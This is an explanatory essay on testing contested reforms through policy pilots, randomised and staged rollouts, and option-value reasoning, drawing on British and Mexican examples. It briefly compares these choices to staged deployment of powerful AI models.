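# Staged Pilots and Rapid Rollout: Testing Contested Reforms and the Deployment of Powerful AI

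## What is a policy pilot, and what is it an alternative to?

A policy pilot is a limited trial that researchers evaluate while the government can still change or drop the policy. Governments run pilots mainly in social policy, including benefits, job schemes, schooling, health services and sentencing. The alternative is to introduce the reform first and study it afterwards, if at all. The order matters a great deal when people dispute a reform, because evidence gathered after a national launch is too late to prevent it.

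Roger Jowell's *Trying It Out* (2003), a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, describes two British schemes from the late 1990s. In 1996 the government began paying Earnings Top-Up, a supplement for low-paid workers without dependent children, in eight areas, and compared them with four areas where nobody could claim it. The supplement helped some people into work and kept others there, though few of those eligible claimed it. The trial finished in 2000 and the scheme never went national, because a new government had been elected that preferred a minimum wage and tax credits, not because the results were bad. In the summer of 1997 the government launched the New Deal for Lone Parents, which gave single parents on benefit a personal adviser to help them find work, also in eight areas. By April 1998 advisers were offering it to new and repeat claimants throughout Britain.

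### Four ways to introduce a reform

Rapid rollout means introducing a reform everywhere at once, or as fast as government offices can deliver it, without waiting for trial results. Britain introduced its National Minimum Wage this way in 1999, during the Earnings Top-Up trial, and raised the pay of some young single claimants above the limit for receiving the supplement.

It can also start in some places and add others later with no plan to test the effect, sometimes because money or staff are short. The New Deal for Communities, a programme for poor neighbourhoods, began in roughly this way. Officials launched it hurriedly in 29 areas, and by Jowell's account they had a piloting strategy only by the time they extended it to more than 50 others. Local and national evaluators studied the programme, and their work helped officials improve it along the way. If nobody does such a study, managers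 may still learn a good deal about delivery, but they do not learn what would have happened without the reform.

A staged rollout can be used to test a reform. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British departments, describes "phased implementation", in which one group gets the reform before another and evaluators compare the two in the meantime. The method works only if results appear in the early group before the later group gets the reform. The New Deal for Lone Parents included such a test. Officials planned to give all lone parents the programme eventually, but they used digits in National Insurance numbers to sort them into ten random groups of about equal size and invited some groups before others.

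The government can also run a pilot after which it may abandon the reform. The Lord Chancellor's Department tried out salaried public defenders in the English criminal courts, and did not promise a national scheme unless the benefits proved greater than the costs. Such a pilot can look identical to a staged rollout with a test for a year or more, with the same areas, forms and evaluators, but only the pilot leaves open the option of rejecting the reform.

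### What a pilot measures, and what comes after

An *impact pilot* measures whether a policy works. The Education Maintenance Allowance pilots, which began in 15 English education authorities in September 1999, tested whether cash would keep 16-to-19-year-olds from poorer homes in education. A *process pilot* tests how to deliver a policy. The Department of Health tried stop-smoking services for a year in 26 districts, found that a voucher for a week's free nicotine replacement did not work, and put the treatment on prescription instead. Many pilots do both. The allowance pilots, for example, grew to eight variants and showed that paying the student worked better than paying the parent.

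An impact pilot needs a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the reform. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group. The estimate can change the verdict on a reform a lot. For example, evaluators estimated that only about 20 per cent of the jobs lone parents found after joining the New Deal were due to the scheme, and that the parents would have found the rest without it.

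The most trusted way to create a comparison group is a *randomised controlled trial* (RCT), in which chance decides who gets the intervention and who serves as the comparison. In 2003 British officials were preparing an RCT at six sites, called the Employment Retention and Advancement scheme, to test whether advisers and financial incentives would help low-paid workers keep their jobs and earn more. The scheme was also unusual because its designers meant the results to influence whether to legislate, as well as what any legislation would contain.

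A *stage gate* is a decision point at which expansion stops unless someone has supplied specified evidence. The public defender pilot's condition about benefits and costs came close to being one. The UK Government's *Test and Learn* (2026), an annex to the Magenta Book on trying out policies in small steps, similarly tells teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins. Jowell doubted that setting criteria in advance could work for a pilot's overall success or failure. He thought departments would hedge any published definition of success until it meant nothing, so he asked them only to publish a timetable for releasing the results.

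*Exit cost* is the money, disruption and political difficulty involved in withdrawing a reform already in place. Ending an allowance that students have built into their budgets is harder than never introducing it. The UK Government notes in its annex that adapting a policy once it is running can be difficult and expensive. It can also be politically difficult, since the British press tends to treat a minister's change of mind as weakness.

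### Jowell's definition, and how many pilots meet it

The number of British policy pilots rose sharply after 1997, and in 2001 the Cabinet Office set up a panel of ten officials and academics to find out how departments were using them. The panel, led by Jowell, a professor at City University in London, surveyed departmental heads of research and interviewed senior civil servants and three ministers. It identified well over 100 pilots that departments had finished in the previous five years or were still running. Including planned pilots, the total was 123 across nine departments. Two other departments reported none.

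Jowell proposed reserving the word "pilot" for "rigorous early evaluations of a policy (or some of its elements)" that come before national rollout, while the evidence can still change the policy. Some schemes that departments called pilots did not meet this definition, because ministers had settled both the policy and its delivery at the outset. Other schemes were genuine trials but had names such as "pathfinder" or "trailblazer". One minister told the panel that there had been a whole range of such labels to choose from.

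It is hard to say how common the mislabelling was. Jowell wrote "some" and gave no number. Ten years later Stefanie Ettelt, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), told a seminar there that the review had found "many" pilots were not pilots in the strict sense, either because nobody evaluated them or because the decisions came before the findings (LSHTM, *Policy Pilots and Evaluation*, 2013). The 2003 text supports "some", though Jowell did complain that governments "too often" rolled a policy out before the pilot's results were in. The count of 100-odd pilots is based largely on what departments themselves reported as pilots, so it may well include some that don't meet his definition.

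Most of the review's 27 recommendations follow from that definition. It recommends that departments pilot a new policy before full-scale introduction wherever they can, but not if the policy is already fixed. They should say in advance whether the pilot is meant to measure impact, test delivery or both, and then let it finish. Ministers and officials closest to the policy should consider staying out of decisions about the pilot's methods and how its findings are released. Britain should use randomised trials more than it had. A pilot that exposes a bad policy should count as a success, because it has spared the government a larger failure. The government still publishes the review as Government Social Research's *Guidance on effective use of pilots across government* (2003).

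Other official definitions are looser. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) defines a pilot as a small-scale, usually short trial of a new policy, intervention or delivery approach. It lists four reasons to run one: to understand implementation, to find evidence of outcomes, to test feasibility and to decide whether to expand. If a minister had already announced the expansion of a small, short trial, the trial would still meet the Treasury's definition, even though it would not help decide whether to expand, but it would clearly not meet Jowell's.

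A single programme can also have more than one purpose. Ettelt studied three sets of Department of Health pilots from after 2006 and found several aims: to experiment, to start local change early, to show other areas how to carry out the policy, and to learn how to run it. Only the first aim leaves open whether the policy should go ahead. Her evaluator colleagues also had to deal with changes in the department's interest while the pilots were running. In one case, officials who had wanted early implementation suddenly asked for rigorous measurement of outcomes, which nobody had planned for.

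### What makes a reform contested

People fall out over reforms for different reasons, and a pilot helps with some of these much more than with others.

A pilot can directly address a disagreement about a reform's effects, such as whether an allowance would keep teenagers in education or mostly go to those who would have stayed on anyway. Evaluators compared students in ten pilot areas with similar students in eleven control areas and found clear improvements in participation and retention. This gave anyone who had opposed the allowance because they thought it would not work a reason to reconsider.

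They may disagree about aims. Drug Treatment and Testing Orders let courts impose treatment and compulsory drug testing as a sentence on people who commit crimes to pay for drugs. The evaluation of the Scottish pilots in Glasgow and Fife found that the orders reduced drug misuse and drug-related offending. Someone who thinks a sentence should above all punish can accept every figure in the evaluation and still object to the orders.

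People may also disagree about who gains and who loses from a reform. The government piloted the Seller's Information Pack in Bristol on 159 houses and flats and 30 plots for new homes. The pack required legal searches, proof of title and a report on the property's condition before a home went on the market. Buyers learned of problems earlier, and the evaluators concluded that consumers benefited. But if the seller has to pay for information that the buyer uses, people may question whether that is fair, and counting failed sales won't settle the question. A pilot can still help identify who loses. Jowell included harm to particular subgroups among the unintended effects that pilots help to catch.

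In practice, people mix these disputes. Opponents of a reform's aims often argue about its effects, probably because that argument is easier to win in public, and a good pilot result may then persuade them less than its sponsors had hoped. Similarly, a bad result may do little to change supporters' minds. Participants in the LSHTM seminar thought it unsurprising that governments do things because they believe in them, since voters elect them for their ideas and values. That seems fair when applied to aims, but it is a poor excuse for a minister who has promised that a reform will cut reoffending or raise employment, because a trial can check those claims.

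### The case for a pilot and the case for speed

Fixing a policy's flaws costs less while the policy is small. The Department of Health replaced its failed nicotine voucher after a trial in 26 districts; without the trial, it might have had to replace the voucher nationwide. Jowell likened pilots to insurance, with a premium of 0.5 to 2 per cent of programme budgets in the one department for which he gave figures. Small trials also let ministers try ideas they would not dare to introduce nationally. Good evidence can also reduce opposition to a reform. In Jowell's account, the Bristol results placated some of the information pack's opponents.

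The case for rapid rollout starts with the harm done by delay, which those percentages leave out. Waiting withholds a benefit from people who need it and gives opponents time. The stop-smoking services turned out to cost under £1,000 for each year of life gained, so the year that smokers elsewhere spent waiting looks harmful in hindsight. Ministers told Jowell's panel that researchers seldom grasped how short the best period for launching a policy was. One minister objected that pilots seem to give deprived people and places unequal access to help. MPs from constituencies neighbouring the education allowance pilots pressed hard for the same money. A supporter of Earnings Top-Up could point out that the trial outlasted the government that began it, whereas a national scheme would at least have had claimants all over the country to defend it.

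Supporters of a reform have other reasons to distrust pilots. Governments sometimes commission one to put off a decision in the hope that the problem will go away, a practice known in Whitehall as the "long grass". A pilot that ends too soon can also make a sound policy look like a failure. Researchers told Jowell's panel that this had happened, though Jowell withheld the names of the schemes.

The argument for speed depends on confidence that the reform works, and where people dispute its effects, opponents lack that confidence. But a pilot is worth much less if ministers have no intention of changing course. Small steps are also impractical for some projects. The UK Government gives the example of infrastructure, where engineers need a complete design before they start to build.

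Developers of powerful AI systems, and governments that might regulate them, now face much the same choice. A company can release a new model to everyone at once, or start with a few users and widen access later. A government can leave that decision to the company or require evidence before each expansion. People disagree about what these systems will do, what they are for and who will benefit. Delay keeps useful tools from people who could use them, but withdrawing a system becomes harder as businesses and public services come to depend on it. Policy evaluators have begun work on a smaller part of the problem. The UK's Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, has added an annex to the Magenta Book on how to measure the impact of AI tools. A government that pilots a benefit or a job scheme can also cancel the policy, whereas the company that built an AI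 model decides who gets it first and when everyone else does, unless the law provides otherwise.

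## How does a randomised or staged pilot measure a reform's effect?

An impact pilot needs a comparison group, which evaluators can form in several ways. In some designs, they randomly select who gets the reform, or who gets it first. In others, officials decide, and the evaluator then has to argue that both groups would have fared much the same without the reform. The choice of design affects how large the pilot has to be, how small an effect it can detect and how long the comparison lasts.

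### Randomising individuals

In the simplest randomised controlled trial, a computer assigns each eligible person to a treatment group, which is offered the reform, or to a control group, which carries on as before. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The English Department of Health ran a trial of this kind between 2006 and 2008 to test Individual Budgets, at 13 sites with over 1,300 users of social care. One group received a budget to buy their own care, and the other received the usual services (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015, *Policy experiments*).

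A random draw spreads motivation, health, family circumstances and unrecorded characteristics about evenly between the groups. If the groups are large, a difference in outcomes is then hard to explain by anything except the reform. Evaluators must also be able to follow up similar proportions of both groups, and one person's treatment must not change another's outcome.

Evaluators normally compare everyone who got the offer, including people who turned it down, with everyone who did not. People who accept tend to differ from those who refuse. They may be more motivated or in greater difficulty, for example, so comparing participants alone would lose the benefit of the random draw. The full comparison measures the effect of making the offer. To estimate the effect of taking part, evaluators divide that result by the difference in take-up between the groups, assuming that the offer does not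 affect people who decline it.

### How many people a pilot needs

A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. Evaluators conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect where there is none (the significance level) and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the trial's power).

Suppose that half of all jobseekers normally find work within a year, and a government wants to know whether a new scheme raises the figure to 55 per cent. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

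n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two employment rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.842 to 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total.

Halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs, so testing reforms with small effects takes very large trials. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52.5 per cent takes about 6,300 people per group, four times as many as detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. Low take-up also increases the number needed. If only 35 per cent of people accept the offer and the reform helps nobody else, the average effect across the group is 35 per cent of the effect among participants, and the trial has to be about eight times larger. Rare outcomes, including most of the severe harms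 that people fear from AI systems, require even larger trials.

### Randomising offices or areas

Evaluators randomise whole clusters, such as offices, schools or districts, when a reform is hard to apply to only some of the people in each one. A jobcentre cannot easily retrain its advisers for only half of its clients, and a school cannot adopt a new timetable for every second pupil. Evaluators then compare average outcomes in the treatment and control clusters. Randomising by cluster also helps to keep the two groups separate. The Whole System Demonstrators, another Department of Health trial, tested remote health monitoring and care technology on over 6,000 people, and Ettelt and colleagues report that each patient's general practice determined their group. The validity of the comparison depends on assigning clusters at random and on the reform having little effect on people in other clusters.

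Cluster trials are much less precise for a given number of people. Clients of one office share the same staff and the same local employers, so their outcomes resemble each other, and the hundredth client tells the evaluator less than the first did. Statisticians measure the resemblance by the *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, which is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters rather than within them. With m people in each cluster, the required sample grows by a factor known as the *design effect*:

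design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each office has 100 clients, an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The trial that needed 1,570 people per group now needs about 9,340, or 94 offices per group and 188 in total.

Adding clients at each office hardly helps. When ρ is 0.05, an office of 100 clients provides as much information as about 17 unrelated people, and an office of 10,000 provides the same information as 20, which is the maximum. The trial would need at least 79 offices per group even if every office were enormous.

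Many government pilots run in only a few areas. Earnings Top-Up, for example, had eight areas with the benefit and four without. Even if those areas had been chosen at random, a simple comparison with ρ at 0.05 would have had 80 per cent power only for a change of at least 19 percentage points or so in an outcome near 50 per cent. With ρ at 0.01, the figure is about 9 points, which is still a larger effect than most job schemes could be expected to have. Good records from before the pilot and careful pairing of similar areas can make much smaller effects detectable. But when a pilot of this size finds "no significant effect", it may have been too small to detect one.

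A trial with very few areas may be unable to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, however large the reform's effect. For example, there are only 20 ways to choose three treatment areas out of six. Even if the reform had no effect, all three treatment areas would do better than all three controls in one of those 20 assignments, and worse in another. A test that looks for effects in both directions therefore cannot produce a p-value below 10 per cent.

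Jowell found that most British social policy pilots tested areas rather than individuals, and that they usually matched each pilot area with a similar one elsewhere instead of assigning areas at random. A matched comparison has all the problems of small samples, and it also assumes that the evaluators matched the areas on everything that mattered. Random assignment among a few chosen areas does not show whether those areas resemble the rest of the country.

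### When a reform affects people outside it

Suppose coaching helps one jobseeker win a vacancy that another would otherwise have filled. If the second person is in the control group, the treatment group gains a job and the control group loses one, so the difference between the groups counts the same job twice. Economists call this effect on someone who did not receive the intervention a *spillover*. Randomising whole areas avoids the double counting if spillovers stay inside the area, but the combined result does not show who lost.

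Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomised twice in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to separate the gains from the losses. In 2007 the French Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to coach people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Caseworkers were supposed to meet each client at least once a week. The agency received 25 per cent of its maximum fee when a client enrolled, another 40 per cent when the client signed a contract for a lasting job, and the remaining 35 per cent if the client was still employed six months later.

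The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they drew lots to decide what share of eligible jobseekers in each market would be offered coaching: none, 25 per cent, 50 per cent, 75 per cent or everyone. They then chose individuals at random within each market to make up that share. This let them compare jobseekers who got no offer in markets where others did with similar jobseekers in markets where nobody did. Without spillovers, the two groups should do equally well.

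They surveyed participants eight months later and focused on the 11,806 respondents who had not reported having a job at the start. In the markets that had coaching, people offered it were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people who were not. But those not offered coaching were 2.1 points less likely to have one than jobseekers in the untouched markets, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. People offered coaching were therefore about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than jobseekers in the untouched markets, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

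Crépon and colleagues first compared jobseekers within the coached markets, the only comparison an ordinary trial would have provided, and estimated that the scheme produced 57 long-term jobs per 1,000 participants. Compared with jobseekers in the untouched markets, participants gained only 36. For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 other eligible jobseekers in the coached markets, and an estimated 48 of them lost out. Together, these estimates imply a net loss of 12 jobs, but the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from that total because its margin of error includes zero. Participants' advantage had disappeared by the 12-month survey, which suggests that the coaching mostly helped some people find work a little sooner.

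The evidence of displacement is weaker than those job counts may suggest. If coached jobseekers took others' jobs, the losses should have grown with the share of people coached, but in the full sample they did not clearly do so. The researchers reasonably attribute this to low statistical power. Only about 35 per cent of those offered coaching took it up, and eligible graduates made up 19 per cent of young jobseekers, so the difference between offering coaching to 25 per cent and to 75 per cent of those graduates involved less than a tenth of a market's young jobseekers. The losses were also concentrated among men, which nobody had predicted and the researchers could not fully explain. But the losses were largest in depressed markets during the recession, which fits a model in which jobs are scarce.

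The trial also undermines the usual way of estimating the effect of taking part from the effect of an offer. People who declined coaching still had to compete with those who accepted it, so the offer may have harmed them. A forecast for a voluntary scheme based on a study with nearly full take-up would therefore be too optimistic, even if adjusted for lower take-up.

### Randomised phase-in and PROGRESA

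Governments often resist permanently excluding a control group from a reform. In a randomised phase-in, such as the one for the New Deal for Lone Parents, everyone eventually gets the reform, but in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The design needs the same assumptions as an ordinary randomised trial, plus the assumption that people who are waiting don't change their behaviour because they know the reform is coming. For example, a family that expects a school grant next year may keep a daughter in school this year, which would make the trial understate the grant's effect.

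The classic case is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to mothers in poor rural households. To receive the full payments, a mother had to ensure that her children attended school more than 85 per cent of the time and that the family kept its clinic appointments. Skoufias (2005), in *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico*, puts the average payment at 20 per cent of a family's previous monthly spending. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, counts about 50,000 eligible communities, far more than the government could afford or manage to add at once. Some communities would have had to wait even without a study, and the evaluation made use of this delay.

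The evaluation covered 506 villages in seven states. The programme started early in 320 of them, and the other 186 served as controls. Researchers surveyed about 24,000 households repeatedly between November 1997 and November 1999. Enrolment in secondary school, where many poor children dropped out, rose by more than 20 per cent for girls and 10 per cent for boys. Most of the gain came from children staying on rather than dropouts returning. Children aged one to five were ill 12 per cent less often than those in the control villages.

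The random draw was less tidy than later summaries suggest. By Skoufias's account, officials drew the 320 treatment villages from a list of 4,546 joining in the programme's second phase, and the 186 control villages from a separate list of 1,850 due to join later. If better-prepared villages had been put on the first list, drawing at random from each list would not have removed the difference. The International Food Policy Research Institute, which evaluated the programme, became actively involved more than a year after the selection, so it could only check afterwards whether the groups were comparable. Its researchers found no significant differences between the two groups' village averages. When they compared individual households, they found more significant differences than chance should produce. They attributed these to the size of the sample, in which even trivial gaps become statistically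 significant.

That explanation is plausible, and for most outcomes the evaluators had some protection if it was wrong. They had surveyed households before the payments began, so they could subtract the change in the control villages from the change in the treatment villages. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time. They could not do this for household consumption, which they had measured only after the programme started. They also surveyed households in both sets of villages that were too well off to qualify, which let them look for spillovers on recipients' neighbours.

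After the November 1999 survey, the control villages began receiving payments too. (Skoufias gives the date as December 1999 in one passage and December 2000 in another.) From then on, researchers could use the original random draw to compare longer exposure with shorter exposure, but not to find out how children would have fared without PROGRESA. The best-known long-run figure, 0.66 extra years of schooling by the end of grade 9, is a projection that adds up the effects seen across different grades, not a result from following children through all nine. Researchers who later studied young children's growth found no difference between the original groups, perhaps because the late starters had caught up. They turned instead to comparison villages added in 2003, which were not part of the original draw.

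### The stepped-wedge trial

A *stepped-wedge* trial extends the phase-in over several dates. Clusters start the reform in random order, a few at each date, and evaluators measure outcomes in all of them throughout. With four groups of offices and five periods, no office has the reform in the first period, and one more group starts in each later period until all of them have it in the fifth.

Evaluators compare offices that have started the reform with offices still waiting in the same period, and they also compare each office with its own past. The second comparison adds precision but needs care, because more offices have the reform in later periods. If employment is rising anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison counts that rise as an effect of the reform. Evaluators have to separate the reform's effect from the trend, which gets harder as the waiting group shrinks, until no untreated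 offices are left in the last period.

Medical researchers have used the design widely, and until recently most analysed it with regression models that estimate a single effect. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, pass on a warning that such models are hard to interpret when the effect differs between clusters or changes over time. Such variation seems likely for many social reforms, since staff take time to learn a new scheme and clients take time to benefit from it. The same problem has caused more trouble in studies of non-randomised rollouts.

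### Staggered rollouts without a random order

Officials choose the order in which most gradual reforms spread. They may start with keen managers or with the districts in most difficulty, so simply comparing early and late offices would mix the reform's effect with the reasons for going first. Evaluators usually use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes instead of levels. The method allows early offices to differ from late ones in any way that stays constant. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

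This assumption is weaker than assuming random order, but it can easily fail. If officials start with offices in a temporary slump, those offices will recover anyway, and the difference-in-differences estimate will wrongly include the recovery in the reform's effect. Evaluators can check whether outcomes in early and late offices followed similar trends before the reform. Roth and Sant'Anna caution that such checks may have little power to detect a problem, so finding no difference in trends is only mildly reassuring.

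For many years researchers analysed staggered rollouts with a *two-way fixed-effects* regression, which gives each office its own baseline, gives each period its own common shift, and attributes what remains to the reform:

outcome = office baseline + period shift + β × (1 if the office has the reform, otherwise 0) + error

β is meant to estimate the reform's effect, but it can be badly wrong even when trends are perfectly parallel. In a hypothetical example with two offices, 50 per cent of clients at each would find work in every period without the reform. The reform adds 2 percentage points in its first period and 10 percentage points in its second, as staff get better at it.

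| Clients finding work (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office, reform from period 2 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Late office, reform from period 3 | 50 | 50 | 52 |

The reform helped every time an office had it, by an average of about 4.7 points. The regression gives an effect of minus 2.

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained such results in 2021 by showing that the regression averages a set of simpler comparisons, each between two groups and two stretches of time. This example has two comparisons, with equal weight. Between periods 1 and 2, the early office improves by 2 points while the late office, still without the reform, does not change, so the comparison correctly gives plus 2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late office improves by 2 points, and the regression uses the early office as the control. But the early office already has the reform, and its results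 rise by 8 points as the reform matures, so the comparison gives 2 minus 8, or minus 6. The average of plus 2 and minus 6 is minus 2. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) works through a similar case and calls comparisons that use an already reformed group as a control "forbidden comparisons".

We can also see the problem by writing β as a weighted sum of the true effects. In this example the weights are 1 for the early office in period 2, ½ for the late office in period 3, and −½ for the early office in period 3. Because the last weight is negative, a larger effect in the early office in period 3 lowers the estimate. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that negative weights are most likely in periods when a large share of groups already have the reform, and for groups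 that have had it longest. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) points out that the estimate can also be positive even if every true effect is negative. In its illustration, which uses the risk of overdose deaths, a policy that reduced deaths everywhere might appear to increase them.

None of this matters if the reform's effect is the same everywhere and over time, because offices that have already adopted it then follow the same trend as those that have not. Few people would assume that a new public service has such a uniform effect.

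The remedy is to compare groups that have the reform only with groups that never get it or have not got it yet. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that these are legitimate controls under parallel trends, and that groups that already have the reform are not. The method of Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna uses only these controls to estimate a separate effect in each period for each set of groups that start at the same time. It then averages the effects with weights that the researcher chooses openly. If the example included a third office that never adopted the reform and stayed at 50 per cent, the method would recover the effects of 2, 10 and 2 points, and their average of 4.7.

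Without that third office, the method can estimate only the first effect, the 2 points in period 2, because both offices have the reform by period 3 and no valid comparison remains. The old regression still produced a number in that situation, which may be partly why it remained popular. A government that wants to know how a reform performs in its second or third year has to leave some places without it for that long.

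Estimates from legitimate comparisons can also be imprecise, and a random order of adoption helps with this. Consider just two groups, one with the reform and one still waiting. Roth and Sant'Anna write the estimate as

effect = (difference between groups afterwards) − b × (difference between groups beforehand)

Difference-in-differences sets b, the share of the earlier difference that is subtracted, to 1. If the order was random, the earlier difference is zero on average, so any value of b gives an unbiased estimate and the researcher can choose the one that leaves the least noise. That value is larger when past outcomes predict future ones well, and close to 0 when they predict little, because subtracting the whole earlier difference would then only add noise. If officials chose the order, the earlier difference may be real, so the researcher cannot choose b just to reduce noise.

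Roth and Sant'Anna applied a version of the method to a course in fair and respectful policing that Chicago gave its officers in random order. The first published study of the course had found large falls in complaints and in the use of force, and its findings influenced the American debate on police reform. Roth and Sant'Anna discovered a statistical error that had inflated the estimates, and they worked with the original researchers on a correction. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, the corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints and a borderline effect on force, with margins of error so wide that the course might have had almost no effect or a large one. The new method used data on the same officers and cut the standard errors, which measure imprecision, by a factor of between 1.4 and 8.4. The effect on complaints remained insignificant, but the new estimates ruled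 out a fall of more than 13 per cent, whereas the corrected analysis could not rule out a fall of up to 33 per cent.

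## When is it worth waiting for a pilot's result?

Even a well-designed pilot takes time, and its result can be wrong. Whether the result is worth waiting for depends mainly on how likely the reform is to do harm, how much is lost with each year of delay, how reliable the pilot is and how hard the reform would be to withdraw. An invented example shows how to weigh these factors.

A government believes that a reform has a 60 per cent chance of being good, which would gain the country £100 million a year, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, which would lose it £80 million a year. The effects last ten years, and gains and losses count equally whenever they occur. A two-year pilot would be so small that its own costs and benefits hardly matter. It has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result if the reform is good, which is the conventional power of a trial, and a 20 per cent chance if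 the reform is bad.

If the government introduces the reform everywhere now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is

0.6 × £1,000m − 0.4 × £800m = £280m

If it pilots first and goes ahead only after a favourable result, the reform has eight years left to run. There is a 48 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.8) that it is good and passes, and an 8 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.2) that it is bad and passes anyway. The expected value is

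0.48 × £800m − 0.08 × £640m = £333m

The pilot's result is worth about £109 million because it blocks most bad reforms, though it also blocks some good ones. Waiting for it costs £56 million, because the reform gains £28 million a year on average. Piloting first is therefore worth about £53 million more than rolling out immediately.

The pilot's lead is fragile. The irrevocable rollout would be better if the same pilot took more than about three and a quarter years, or if the government were more than about 65 per cent confident in the reform, instead of 60. A reform that lasted twenty years, however, would raise the pilot's lead to £189 million, because the delay would take up a smaller part of the reform's life.

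People who dispute a reform disagree about its chance of success, which we have put at 60 per cent. A supporter who puts it at 80 per cent values immediate rollout at £640 million and the pilot at £486 million, so will see the pilot as a waste of two years. An opponent who puts it at 40 per cent expects immediate rollout to lose £80 million, but values the pilot at £179 million, which is better than rejecting the reform outright. Moderate opponents therefore have more reason to want a pilot than confident supporters do, provided that both trust it to measure the right things.

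### Option value

Economists worked out the general argument for waiting in the 1970s, while studying dams and forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that uncertainty about environmental damage generally justifies some restriction on developing land. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Economists have since applied this kind of reasoning to investment by firms and to the pace of AI adoption.

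The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, perhaps because nobody has yet studied its species. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but if the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, once it knows more. Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. In the reform example, those commitments are irrevocable rollout, worth £280 million, and permanent rejection, worth nothing, so the pilot's quasi-option value is £53 million.

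Waiting has this value only if the decision is uncertain and hard to reverse, and the government will learn something in the meantime. As the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if further study cannot resolve the uncertainty. A minister who commissions a pilot too small to detect a plausible effect delays the decision and learns very little.

The theory implies that the prospect of learning should push a government towards whichever choice keeps more options open, but not that it should always wait before doing something irreversible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the 1974 papers established this effect for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later economists argued that the effect often fails when a decision-maker can choose how much to invest and benefits are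 not proportional. Narain and colleagues, who include one of the 1974 authors, reply that it holds much more widely than those critics thought, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that a government that delays climate controls to avoid wasting money may allow permanent warming. Likewise, people who die during a successful pilot of a health reform do not benefit from the later rollout. The option value of waiting may also be small compared with other uncertainties. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Similarly, in the reform example, five more percentage points of confidence eliminate the pilot's advantage.

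### If the government can withdraw the reform

Few reforms are completely irreversible. Suppose the government introduces the reform everywhere, evaluates it for two years with the same accuracy as the pilot, and withdraws it if the result is unfavourable. The table shows the possible outcomes in millions of pounds.

| Reform and result | Chance | Irrevocable rollout | Pilot first | Rollout with withdrawal |
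|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, favourable | 48% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Good, unfavourable | 12% | 1,000 | 0 | 200 − exit cost |
| Bad, favourable | 8% | −800 | −640 | −800 |
| Bad, unfavourable | 32% | −800 | 0 | −160 − exit cost |
| Expected value | | 280 | 333 | 389 − 0.44 × exit cost |

If withdrawing the reform costs nothing, rapid rollout beats the pilot by £56 million, the average gain from having the reform for the first two years. But there is a 44 per cent chance that the government will have to withdraw it. Rollout is therefore the better choice if the exit cost is below about £127 million (£56 million divided by 0.44).

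After an unfavourable result, there is still a 27 per cent chance that the reform is good, because 12 of every 44 such results come from good reforms. Keeping the reform for the remaining eight years would then lose £247 million on average. If withdrawal costs more than that, the government should keep the reform even though it now believes the reform is probably harmful. The evaluation then doesn't affect the decision, and the rollout is worth £280 million, the same as an irrevocable one. If withdrawal costs between £127 million and £247 million, the government should withdraw after an unfavourable result, but it would have done better to pilot.

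The cost of withdrawing a reform can be hard to estimate in advance. It is high for Universal Credit, which merged six British benefits into one. Governments can lower the cost by keeping the old service running for a while or writing an expiry date into the law. But a minister who fears that the next government will repeal a reform may try to make withdrawal as expensive as possible.

### Does a full rollout teach as much as a pilot?

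The £389 million estimate rests on the generous assumption that evaluators learn as much from a national rollout as from a pilot. A rollout does provide better evidence in some ways, because it covers far more people and ordinary staff deliver it under ordinary conditions. But it leaves no comparison group, so evaluators may mistake an economic recovery or an existing trend for an effect of the reform.

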